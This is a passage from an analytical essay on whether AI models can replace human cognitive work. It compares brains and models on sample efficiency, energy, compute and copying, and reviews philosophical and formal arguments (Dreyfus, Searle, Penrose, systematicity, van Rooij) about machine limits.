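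Fear of spiders illustrates how the two systems could work together. A crude circuit in the brainstem reacts to anything small that scuttles, and the child flinches. The learning system learns to predict the flinch from whatever else the child perceives, including the shape of the animal and the word "spider". Later, the word alone can cause alarm, although the genome contains no information about English. Each innate reaction thus gives the learning system a label for what the child is experiencing at that moment.

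Some evidence supports parts of this proposal. Zador notes that monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first encounter them. Shimon Ullman and colleagues showed in 2012 that a simple built-in cue can help a machine too. Their program searched unlabelled video for things that moved and set another object in motion. The thing that moves the object is usually a hand, so the program learned to recognize hands, and then used them to learn where people were looking.

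However, no one has shown that innate rewards account for a large share of the 100,000-fold difference in data. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical networks on a child's experience with and without these rewards. If the rewards helped, engineers could add them, since a computer can run a reward circuit as easily as a brainstem can. But neuroscientists do not know most of the brain's rewards well enough to write them down.

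### Learning from the senses, from experience and from text

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks the comparison of words misses where children get most of their data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes per second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A language model that trains on 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each receives about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. By this count, the child has no advantage in sample efficiency. The result depends heavily on the data rate assumed for the child, and in early 2024 LeCun used a rate ten times as high.

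LeCun infers that text alone cannot lead to human-level intelligence. He wants machines to learn a world model from video and use it to plan, by predicting the consequences of possible actions. His designs predict an abstract description of the next scene instead of every pixel. If a ball rolls behind a sofa, the model should predict that it will come out on the other side, but need not predict the pattern of light on the carpet.

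One objection is that bytes are a poor measure of information, since each moment of vision is much like the one before. LeCun replies that a learner needs this repetition to discover regularities. A stronger objection is that people blind from birth receive none of this visual data, yet they learn to speak and reason well and even know a great deal about how things look. They still touch things and move around, though, so their case doesn't show that text alone is enough.

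*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) gives a reason why a system may learn more per byte from text than from video. A vocabulary contains thousands of useful distinctions that earlier generations worked out. Few people could invent a system of numbers, but nearly everyone can learn one, and people without number words have trouble with exact quantities. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language also have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding what others think. A system that learns to predict language also learns many of these distinctions.

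LeCun's argument is therefore weakest for office work, most of which consists of text, numbers and images on a screen. It is stronger for a chemist who must notice that a reaction looks wrong. It is also weaker for current models trained on pictures and video as well as text.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to imitation more than to text. He holds that an intelligent system has a goal, acts, and learns from the results. A language model in pretraining learns what a person would say next, but gets no feedback from the world on whether the statement was right. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver predicted that systems would come to learn mainly from their own interactions and so go beyond human knowledge.

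The Go program AlphaGo Zero is the best example in Sutton's favour. It learned only by playing against itself, and it won 100 games to none against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But it needed 4.9 million games of practice to become better than people, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime.

Go also provides a result for every game, however badly a beginner plays. A language model with random weights would almost never earn a reward for a written answer. If it chose among 50,000 tokens at random, its chance of producing one particular 20-token answer would be about 1 in 10⁹⁴. Training the model to imitate human text first makes good answers common enough for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen them. Sutton is probably right that imitation alone has limits, but developers already combine it with reinforcement learning.

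Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, agrees with Sutton about animals but doubts they are the right model for AI. A zebra can run soon after birth, so not all of its abilities come from its own experience. Evolution supplied the rest, and engineers cannot rerun evolution. They use human text as a practical substitute, which produces a different kind of mind that Karpathy calls a "ghost". He also suspects that language models remember too much, and would like a smaller system that can still reason but looks up facts. Zador's bottleneck has a similar effect, since a genome has room for general rules but not for a large store of facts.

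Sutton replies that people are animals too, and that the principles by which a squirrel learns matter more than the abilities peculiar to humans. Even if he is right about people, machines may not have to learn the same way. Karpathy's distinction implies that what people find easy is a poor guide to which work a text-trained system will do well. Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that perception and movement rest on a billion years of evolution while abstract thought is a recent trick. If so, people have the least built-in advantage in the abstract work that offices pay for.

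### Learning an unfamiliar game

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knows. His ARC-AGI tests are attempts to do this. The first versions were coloured-grid puzzles in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error.

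Scores rose quickly. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The foundation later reported that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

GPT-6 Astra also has a score of 99.9% from the same day, but it is not comparable with the others because it was obtained with a different harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages its record of what has happened. The 62.7% comes from a standard harness that works the same way for every developer's models, while the 99.9% comes from one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the record. The 37-point difference is therefore not progress over time. It suggests that much of what the model lacked with the standard harness was a good way of keeping track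 of its own experience, which software outside the network could supply.

These results refute the claim that deep networks cannot learn the rules of an unfamiliar setting by exploring it, since a model can now learn a new game in one session. They do not show that the networks match people's sample efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because a person comes to the game with perhaps a few hundred million words of language experience and a large model probably with trillions. Developers can also train models on games of the same style, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase is due to that.

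### Where examples or checks are scarce

How much sample efficiency matters in a job depends on whether many examples of good work exist and whether a computer can check an attempt.

| | A computer can check the result | Only people or time can check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Many examples** | Writing common types of software | Drafting routine letters |
| **Few examples** | Proving a theorem in a new field, in a formal language | Planning a company's entry into a new market |

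When many examples exist, a model can learn by imitation. Its poor sample efficiency costs the developer money but not the customer, because all copies of the model share one training run. When results can be checked automatically, a model can produce its own experience, as AlphaGo Zero did. Programming has both many examples and automatic checks, which makes it unusually favourable for machines, so success in programming is weak evidence about how machines will do at work that has neither.

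How long a model takes to learn a skill can depend heavily on how long each attempt takes to check. Suppose it needs 10,000 scored attempts. If each takes one second to test, a single machine can finish them in under three hours. If each is a marketing campaign that takes three months to judge, running them one after another would take 2,500 years, and no company could run them all at once. A marketing director learns from perhaps a few dozen campaigns, helped by everything else they know about people. A model can compete only if it learns from about as few campaigns, or if what it learned from text and easily checked tasks carries over to the new market.

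## Energy, computing power and copying

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts. A data centre serves millions of people at once, so a fair comparison needs the energy used for a single piece of work. People often compare the total power figures directly to argue that deep learning is a wasteful way of producing intelligence. An employer will care more about what the work costs than how much energy it uses.

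### Neurons and chips

Neurons are slow and noisy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) estimates that they average between 0.1 and 1 spike per second. The chance that a spike arriving at a synapse releases any transmitter can be below 10% or above 90%, depending on the synapse. One study that Carlsmith cites estimates that the strength of a synapse carries at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish 26 levels. AI chips usually use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, switch more than a billion times a second and very rarely make an error.

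The brain makes up for its slowness by doing a great many things at once. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky cites a rule of thumb that anything a brain does as quickly as recognizing an object takes at most 100 sequential steps. A fast machine can imitate 1,000 simultaneous operations by doing them one after another, but a slow parallel machine can't always match a fast serial one, because some calculations need each result before the next step can begin. A chip should therefore be able to quickly do some tasks that would take a brain a very long time.

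The brain's main advantage as hardware is that it stores the strength of each connection at the connection itself, whereas a chip has to fetch its weights from memory. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token, at one byte per weight, and runs on a chip that reads 8 trillion bytes and does 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the figures for a leading chip of 2025. Each weight requires a multiplication and an addition, so a token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, or 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic. Reading the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds, which is 250 times as long. Operators get around this by serving many users together, so that the chip can use each weight for all of them before fetching the next.

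### Energy per answer and per task

Google published one of the few figures for energy use per prompt from a large commercial AI service. According to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that. A narrower counting method used in earlier studies gives 0.10 Wh for the same prompt.

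*TokWatt* (2026) collects estimates for other kinds of use. Dividing each by 20 watts gives the time in which a brain would use the same amount of energy:

| Use | Energy | Range | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 1 minute |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | 14 minutes |
| One task delegated to an agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | 7.5 hours |

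The figure for agents comes from a single source and doesn't account for how long a person would need for the task. The agent used less energy than a person's brain would if the task takes a person a week, but far more if it takes an hour. A brain also needs a body, which uses around 100 watts at rest.

Agents use so much energy partly because they often leave the hardware idle. In the experiments in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), an agent working alone used 63 times as much energy per output token as a system serving as many requests as it could handle. With only one user, the chip fetches the model's weights to produce a single token, and it sits idle while the agent runs a test or opens a file. Extended reasoning increased energy use by producing 21% to 75% more tokens per problem, at almost the same energy per token.

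Energy per token can also be misleading when a model fails and has to try again. In *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), Panigrahy and Tyagi propose dividing the energy of all attempts, including failures, by the number of goals achieved. If a small model uses 10 Wh per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, each success takes 50 Wh on average. A larger model that uses 30 Wh per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time needs about 33 Wh. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) uses a similar measure that also includes the energy used between calls to the model.

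At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 150 Wh of electricity costs about two cents, so the brain's efficiency does not protect most office work from substitution. Electricity matters more as a limit on the total work machines can do. A data centre that draws one gigawatt could run about 160 million tasks a day that each use 150 Wh.

### How much computing the brain does

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to find out how much computing power would be enough to do whatever the brain does. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The main estimate multiplies three quantities:

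- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average. Faster rates would take too much energy. One study calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.
- Each spike at a synapse takes 1 to 100 operations to model. The low figure treats a spike as adding one number, the weight, to the receiving cell's voltage. The high figure allows for more complicated chemistry.

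Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ operations per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷.

The estimate leaves out the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires. For a simple integrate-and-fire neuron, this takes 5,000 to 13,000 operations per second, or around 10¹⁵ for 100 billion neurons, which is within the estimate's range. But some deep networks trained to imitate single neurons use 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ operations per second per cell, which would bring the total for the whole brain to between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹. Such figures depend heavily on the network's design, as the work on the simulated pyramidal cell showed.

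The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information sets a looser physical limit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most roughly 10²² erasures per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match the brain, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed.

Whether the brain computes far more efficiently than a chip, as is commonly believed, depends on which estimate of the brain's operations per second is right. If the 2025 chip draws 1,000 watts, it does 4 × 10¹² operations per joule. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts would be about 12 times as efficient. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, the brain would be 1,250 times as efficient, but at 10¹³ the chip would be eight times as efficient as the brain.

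These estimates also assume that a computer has enough memory, and moves data fast enough, to keep its processors fully busy, which is hard at this scale. Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, but he would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every time step. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) conclude in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory and the connections between chips, rather than raw processing power, are now the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain.

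### A brain's working day in tokens

At an estimated 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain does about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations in eight hours. The model with 100 billion active weights needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, ignoring the extra computation for attention over long texts, so it could produce about 140 million tokens with the same number of operations.

| Operations per second | Tokens in eight hours | Cost at $10 per million tokens |
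|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.4 million | $14 |
| 10¹⁵ | 140 million | $1,440 |
| 10¹⁷ | 14 billion | $144,000 |

Even the lowest figure is more than 50 times what a person could type in eight hours without stopping, but the model wouldn't necessarily do 50 people's work. Much of the brain's activity during a working day goes into seeing, moving and keeping the body running. Many of the model's tokens may go into failed attempts, and more tokens won't help if the model can't do the task at all.

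The estimates were not meant to measure useful work. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying a steel one. An engineer could calculate how many bricks would do the job of the steel, but a better design might need far fewer. Carlsmith also points out that computers in 2020 already covered the most plausible range. A $10,000 chip could do about 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10¹⁷. These computers still couldn't do a lawyer's job because the necessary software didn't exist.

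### Forecasts based on the brain

Some researchers have nevertheless used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when machines will match people. Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* scaled up from the retina to estimate that the whole brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002 without coming close to human abilities. Moravec expected human equivalence in about 40 years, when a personal computer would be fast enough, according to readers who checked the book and commented on Yudkowsky's essay. In the essay, Yudkowsky had described Moravec's forecast as a failed prediction of human-level AI by about 2010.

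Training a deep learning system takes far more computation than running it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy therefore estimated the number of operations needed to train a human-level system, using a weighted average of several "biological anchors". Some were based on the size of the brain and the number of examples a network that large would need. Another counted the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution, more than 10⁴⁰ operations. She then projected when someone could afford that much training. *Biological Anchors* reports that she gave "transformative" AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

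Yudkowsky rejected using biology to estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need. The brain uses 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy in very different ways, and he argued that they use computation just as differently. He also argued that evolution searched blindly, so the amount of computation it used is a poor guide to what engineers will need. In his view, the amount they need depends on how much people know about building AI, and it falls as they learn more.

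Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that her argument did not assume today's methods would be the ones to succeed. Carl Shulman replied to Yudkowsky that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, so it made sense for forecasters to concentrate on computing power.

Computer chess has improved through both faster hardware and better algorithms. Paul Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 world computer championship with modern ones. A team could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computing if it had used modern algorithms, and with less than a thousandth if it had used modern hardware. But reaching the level of play of 2015 also took new algorithms, because the old program could hardly make use of enough modern hardware to play that well.

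*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) reviews Cotra's forecast. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3. She based her estimate for algorithms mainly on one study of image classifiers and warned that this was the part of the forecast she had researched least. Overall, effective computing power (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

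Alexander puts the gap that computing power had to cross at about twelve orders of magnitude. The time needed is

years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth)

A gap of a factor of 10¹² takes 21.6 years to close at 3.6-fold annual growth and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander considers Cotra's original date no longer plausible, but thinks her assumption of steady, measurable progress has held up. He notes that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. I would trust the corrected inputs more than the corrected date, because researchers can check how fast computing power grew but not yet how much of it human-level AI requires, which was the part Yudkowsky disputed.

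### Mortal computation and copying

Any suitable computer can load a model's weights from a file and run the same model, an advantage of digital hardware that counts of operations don't include. The strengths of a person's synapses are useful only among that person's own neurons, so any knowledge the person hasn't passed on is lost when the brain dies. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" for systems such as the brain, whose knowledge can't outlive their hardware.

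This durability requires energy, because every chip must follow the same instructions precisely and use enough power to tell a 0 from a 1 reliably. Analogue hardware could use much less. If a voltage represents an input and the conductance of a component represents a weight, the resulting current is their product, without digital multiplication. But no two analogue devices would be exactly alike, so each would have to learn weights suited to its own irregularities, and those weights would work badly in any other device.

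People have to share what they know by talking, writing and demonstrating. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries around 100 bits. The 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model hold as many bits as 65 billion sentences. Reciting that many sentences, at one every five seconds, would take about 10,000 years. A computer can copy all the weights in minutes, though not every bit in them is useful knowledge.

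Copies can also learn together. Suppose two copies each have a weight of 1 and train on different texts. The first copy's text gives that weight a gradient of −0.4, and the second's gives 0.2. The average is −0.1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, both copies change the weight to 1.01. Each has now learned from both texts, though it trained on only one. Developers use this method to spread training over thousands of chips. Copies already working for different employers have fixed weights and don't yet pool their experience this way.

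Copying also greatly reduces the cost of training per task:

cost per task = training cost / number of tasks + running cost

A training run that costs $1 billion adds 5 cents to the cost of each task if copies of the model do 20 billion tasks, but $50 if they do only 20 million. Law schools, by contrast, have to train every lawyer separately. Copying helps least with knowledge that only one employer can use, because the cost of acquiring it is spread over few tasks.

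Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. If one of ten human translators misunderstands a legal term, the other nine may notice. If one copy of a model misunderstands it, the others probably will too, so asking a second copy to check the first is a weak safeguard.

### The price of finished work

An employer deciding whether to replace a person compares prices per completed task. Suppose an attempt by a model costs a, a person's check of the result costs h, and the model succeeds with probability p. If the checker catches every failure and the model keeps trying until it succeeds, the expected price is

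(a + h) / p

If each attempt costs $2 to run and $5 to check, and half of attempts succeed, each finished task costs $14 on average. Halving the model's price lowers this only to $12, while raising the success rate to 90% lowers it to $7.78. This calculation underestimates the cost of hard tasks, because a model that fails once is more likely to fail again.

Published estimates of AI price trends differ widely. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. Later that year, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that the price was falling about 5- to 10-fold a year for advanced models. In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord examined long software tasks and found some evidence that the cost of AI labour per hour of human work replaced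 was rising for tasks at the limit of what models could do.

These trends can all be real, because the price of last year's level of ability may fall sharply while customers pay more for this year's higher level, which often comes from letting a model work for longer. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a task takes 20 times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

Agents process much more text than chatbots. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, in which the median agent request contained 68,000 tokens of context, compared with 750 to 1,050 for a chat. But the system had already processed and stored about 63,000 of those tokens, leaving about 5,000 new ones, five to seven times as many as in a chat. The total number of tokens can therefore greatly overstate how much more energy an agent request uses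 than a chat.

For routine work that models already do reliably, the price of the model will probably soon matter less than the cost of checking its work. In the example above, each finished task would still cost $10 if the model were free, all of it for paying the person who checks the results.

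## General arguments about what a machine unlike the brain can do

Some of the best-known arguments against thinking machines are meant to show that no computer, or nothing that learns from data, could match the human mind. They don't depend on the machine lacking a particular part, such as dendrites or lasting memory. Such an argument bears on the replacement of workers only if it shows a limit on what machines can do, and not just on whether they understand or feel anything. If the same reasoning would also prove that a brain can't do the work, one of its premises must be false.

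### Dreyfus on skill and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticizing AI research in 1965 and set out his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In outline:

1. Experts see at once what matters in a situation. They do this without applying rules, thanks to a body, needs and long practice among other people.
2. A computer can only apply explicit rules to explicit facts.
3. Rules can't replace the expert's sense of what matters, because each rule needs another rule for when to apply it, and so on without end.

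Dreyfus's claim is about performance, and it doesn't rule out brains, because they come with bodies. It was a good criticism of the AI of its day, when programmers tried to write down common sense as a list of facts. But nobody writes rules of relevance for a deep network, so the second premise doesn't describe one. Dreyfus recognized this difference, and in 1988 he and his brother Stuart wrote more favourably about neural networks, though they doubted that a network would generalize as people do unless it had human needs, emotions and a similar kind of body. LeCun's case for learning from video raises a milder version of the same concern.

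Douglas Lenat, who led the largest project to write down common sense, countered with the case of a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind, could not use her hands and had learned about the world mostly from books that others read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings and a body that moved through the world. That is true, but the premise is hard to test on people because they all have bodies.

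Machines are a better test of Dreyfus's premise, and chess and Go programs have beaten the best human players without having bodies. The premise is more plausible for work such as calming a frightened patient, where much depends on how things feel to a person. Text contains many descriptions of such feelings, but whether these can substitute well enough for having the feelings is an empirical question that his argument can't settle.

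### Searle on understanding

In 1980 John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese questions by matching the shapes of the symbols. His answers would be as good as a native speaker's, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He argued that a program only manipulates symbols by their form, that understanding requires grasping their meaning, and that no amount of symbol manipulation is enough to produce understanding.

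Many critics replied that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. He took the same view of a program that simulated every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, so his argument doesn't depend on any difference between deep learning and neural computation. He exempted real brains only because he held that their biology produces understanding, and he did not explain how it does so.

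Searle assumes that the Chinese room's answers are perfect, so a company that needed Chinese letters answered could use the room. People who predict that a model will fail at a job because it "doesn't really understand" usually mean that it will make mistakes in unusual cases. They may be right, but Searle's argument is not evidence for that.

Houghton, Kazanina and Sukumaran (2023), in *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism*, describe three possible responses to fluent machines. We can claim that their language will always differ from ours in some vital way, accept that they think, or explain why something that uses language does not think. They add that we would still distinguish a loved one from a perfect simulation. The same kind of distinction matters in some paid work. A hospice visitor's company may comfort a patient only because a person has chosen to come, in which case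 a machine that said the same words would not be a full substitute.

### Penrose on non-computable thought

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in two books, published in 1989 and 1994, that mathematicians do something no computer can. He built on an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas made in 1961, which *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes. Both rely on Gödel's theorem, which states that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The argument runs:

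1. Suppose that a program F produces exactly the mathematical truths that a certain mathematician can recognize.
2. If F is consistent, there is a statement G(F) that is true but that F can't prove.
3. The mathematician can see that G(F) is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that F can't, which contradicts the first step.

The third step is the weak one, because the mathematician can see that G(F) is true only by knowing that F is consistent, and a program equivalent to a human mathematician would be far too complicated to check. Without that knowledge, the mathematician can establish only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove the same conditional statement. People are also bad at judging consistency. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, trusted his own axioms until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

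Penrose's argument does concern performance, and it would apply to brains too if they worked by any known physics, because computers can approximate known physics as closely as one likes. Penrose accepted this and concluded that the brain uses physics not yet discovered. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this physics operates in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that quantum states there would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and others dispute his figures, but there is still no good evidence that thought depends on such states.

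Even if Penrose were right, it is unclear which human work machines would be unable to do. Any finite list of questions and answers is computable, since a program can simply contain the list, and a mathematician produces only finitely many theorems in a career. The practical question is how a machine could find those theorems with a reasonable amount of time and computing power, which Gödel's theorem doesn't address.

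### Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus on systematic thought

Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that neural networks fail to explain it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) restates the argument with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A symbolic system builds each sentence from the parts a, b and R, so a system that can represent one of them can represent all four by default. A neural network could instead store the sentences as four unrelated items. It might behave perfectly, but its design would not explain why it can represent all four sentences and not just three.

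Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument was about explaining the mind, and that the two accepted that networks could carry out a symbolic system's operations. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) likewise notes that they put no limit on the abilities a network can implement. They had to allow for this, since brains are networks of neurons. Their argument therefore doesn't bear on whether networks can replace human cognitive work.

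In work published from 1998 onwards, Gary Marcus trained networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, a person answers 1111, but the networks tended to answer 1110. The failure comes from backpropagation, which changes a weight only when that weight's input isn't 0. The last input was always 0 in training, so the weights leading from it never changed. Marcus concluded that people learn rules about variables, such as "the output is the same as the input, whatever that is", and that networks of this type don't.

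Engineers can fix this example without adding symbols. If a network applies the same weights to every digit, as a convolutional network does, what it learns from copying the other digits also works for the last one. But the broader worry is that networks learn patterns that hold only within the range of their training, and researchers have to test that case by case.

### Tests of systematic generalization

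Lake and Baroni (2023) ran the best-known test in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They gave 25 people 14 examples from a made-up language and asked them to interpret ten new phrases. Some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. For example, if "fep" means a green circle and "fep blicket" means three green circles, then "kiki blicket" should mean three circles of whatever colour "kiki" stands for.

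A small transformer did the same task. It had first trained on a long series of similar languages whose word meanings kept changing, so it had to work out the meanings from the examples in its input rather than memorize them.

| | People | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turned each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

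The network's accuracy closely matched people's partly because Lake and Baroni also trained it on the kinds of wrong answers people gave, at about the same rate. Their most systematic network got everything right when it gave its single best answer each time. The method also brought error rates below 1% on parts of two standard tests that combine new words in familiar sentence structures.

Goodale and Mascarenhas examined a version of the network trained only on correct answers. They gave it 100 random phrases in the same language and tried every assignment of words to colours. It always interpreted 51 of the phrases correctly, always got 25 wrong, and got the other 24 right only for some assignments. On one phrase, its accuracy was 62% when it had to generalize to green and 16% when it had to generalize to yellow. The network had trained on rules that produce two to eight circles, and it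 could not learn to repeat something once or nine times. When they retrained it without any rules of length four, it could not reliably handle rules of that length.

They didn't test people on the new phrases, and some of those may be hard for people too. But almost anyone who can repeat a colour eight times could repeat it nine times. Their results refute the claim that this network is perfectly systematic and closely fit Marcus's worry about training ranges. They are weaker evidence about large language models, which train on a far wider range of material. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that GPT-4 got only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but GPT-4 dates from 2023.

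Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) defend a more favourable view of large models in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* They observe that models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, such as by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Even with GPT-2, an early and weak model, about 67% of generated sentences had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. They concede that a misspelling or a change of tone can still alter a model's response in ways that make no sense. But people aren't fully systematic either, and both people and models are more likely to accept a bad argument if its conclusion is believable.

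*KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested open-source language models on questions that require both complete knowledge of a small domain and several logical steps. One such question might ask which of Germany's neighbours are in the European Union but don't use the euro. The models answered between 16% and 44% of the questions correctly. Extra computation while answering raised scores by at most 4.4 percentage points, and looking things up raised them by at most 3.8. Some of the failures came from missing facts and others from failing to identify which facts were needed, so the scores don't isolate the ability to combine ideas.

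Researchers don't yet know when training produces systematic behaviour. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that larger models and more data can help models handle new combinations correctly if the training examples cover enough of the possibilities, but that good coverage is not always enough. Most of that work used small, controlled settings rather than modern language models after reinforcement learning.

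GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with the claim that models are generally unable to apply rules in new situations. The remaining problem for an employer is that a model's failures can be hard to predict from its successes. A manager can safely assume that a person who correctly processes invoices with two to eight items can also process one with nine, but it is worth checking whether a model can.

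### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that nobody can build a human-like mind by machine learning in a practical amount of time. They grant that cognition is a form of computation. They also give their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, perfect data and any learning method that anyone will ever invent.

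Dr. Ingenia can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, which consists of situations paired with things people might do in them. A string of n bits describes each situation s. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation s. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time. The program only has to beat that rate by a small margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If the margin is 1/n² and n is 100, a success rate of 1.01% is enough. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

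The proof connects it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. In one version, "noticeably" means by more than 1/2^√n, which for n = 10,000 is 1/2¹⁰⁰. The task is to determine which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, so on assumptions most computer scientists accept, no method can solve every case efficiently.

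The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that an efficient method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and run M on samples from it.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none does.
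5. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so M can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They apply this conclusion both to replacing workers with AI and to using AI as a model of the mind.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D changes meaning partway through the proof. D starts as the distribution of human behaviour. But the second step runs M on whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, so the proof needs a method that can learn from *any* distribution a computer can sample efficiently. A method that works only on human behaviour would fit the original description but would not work in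 the second step.

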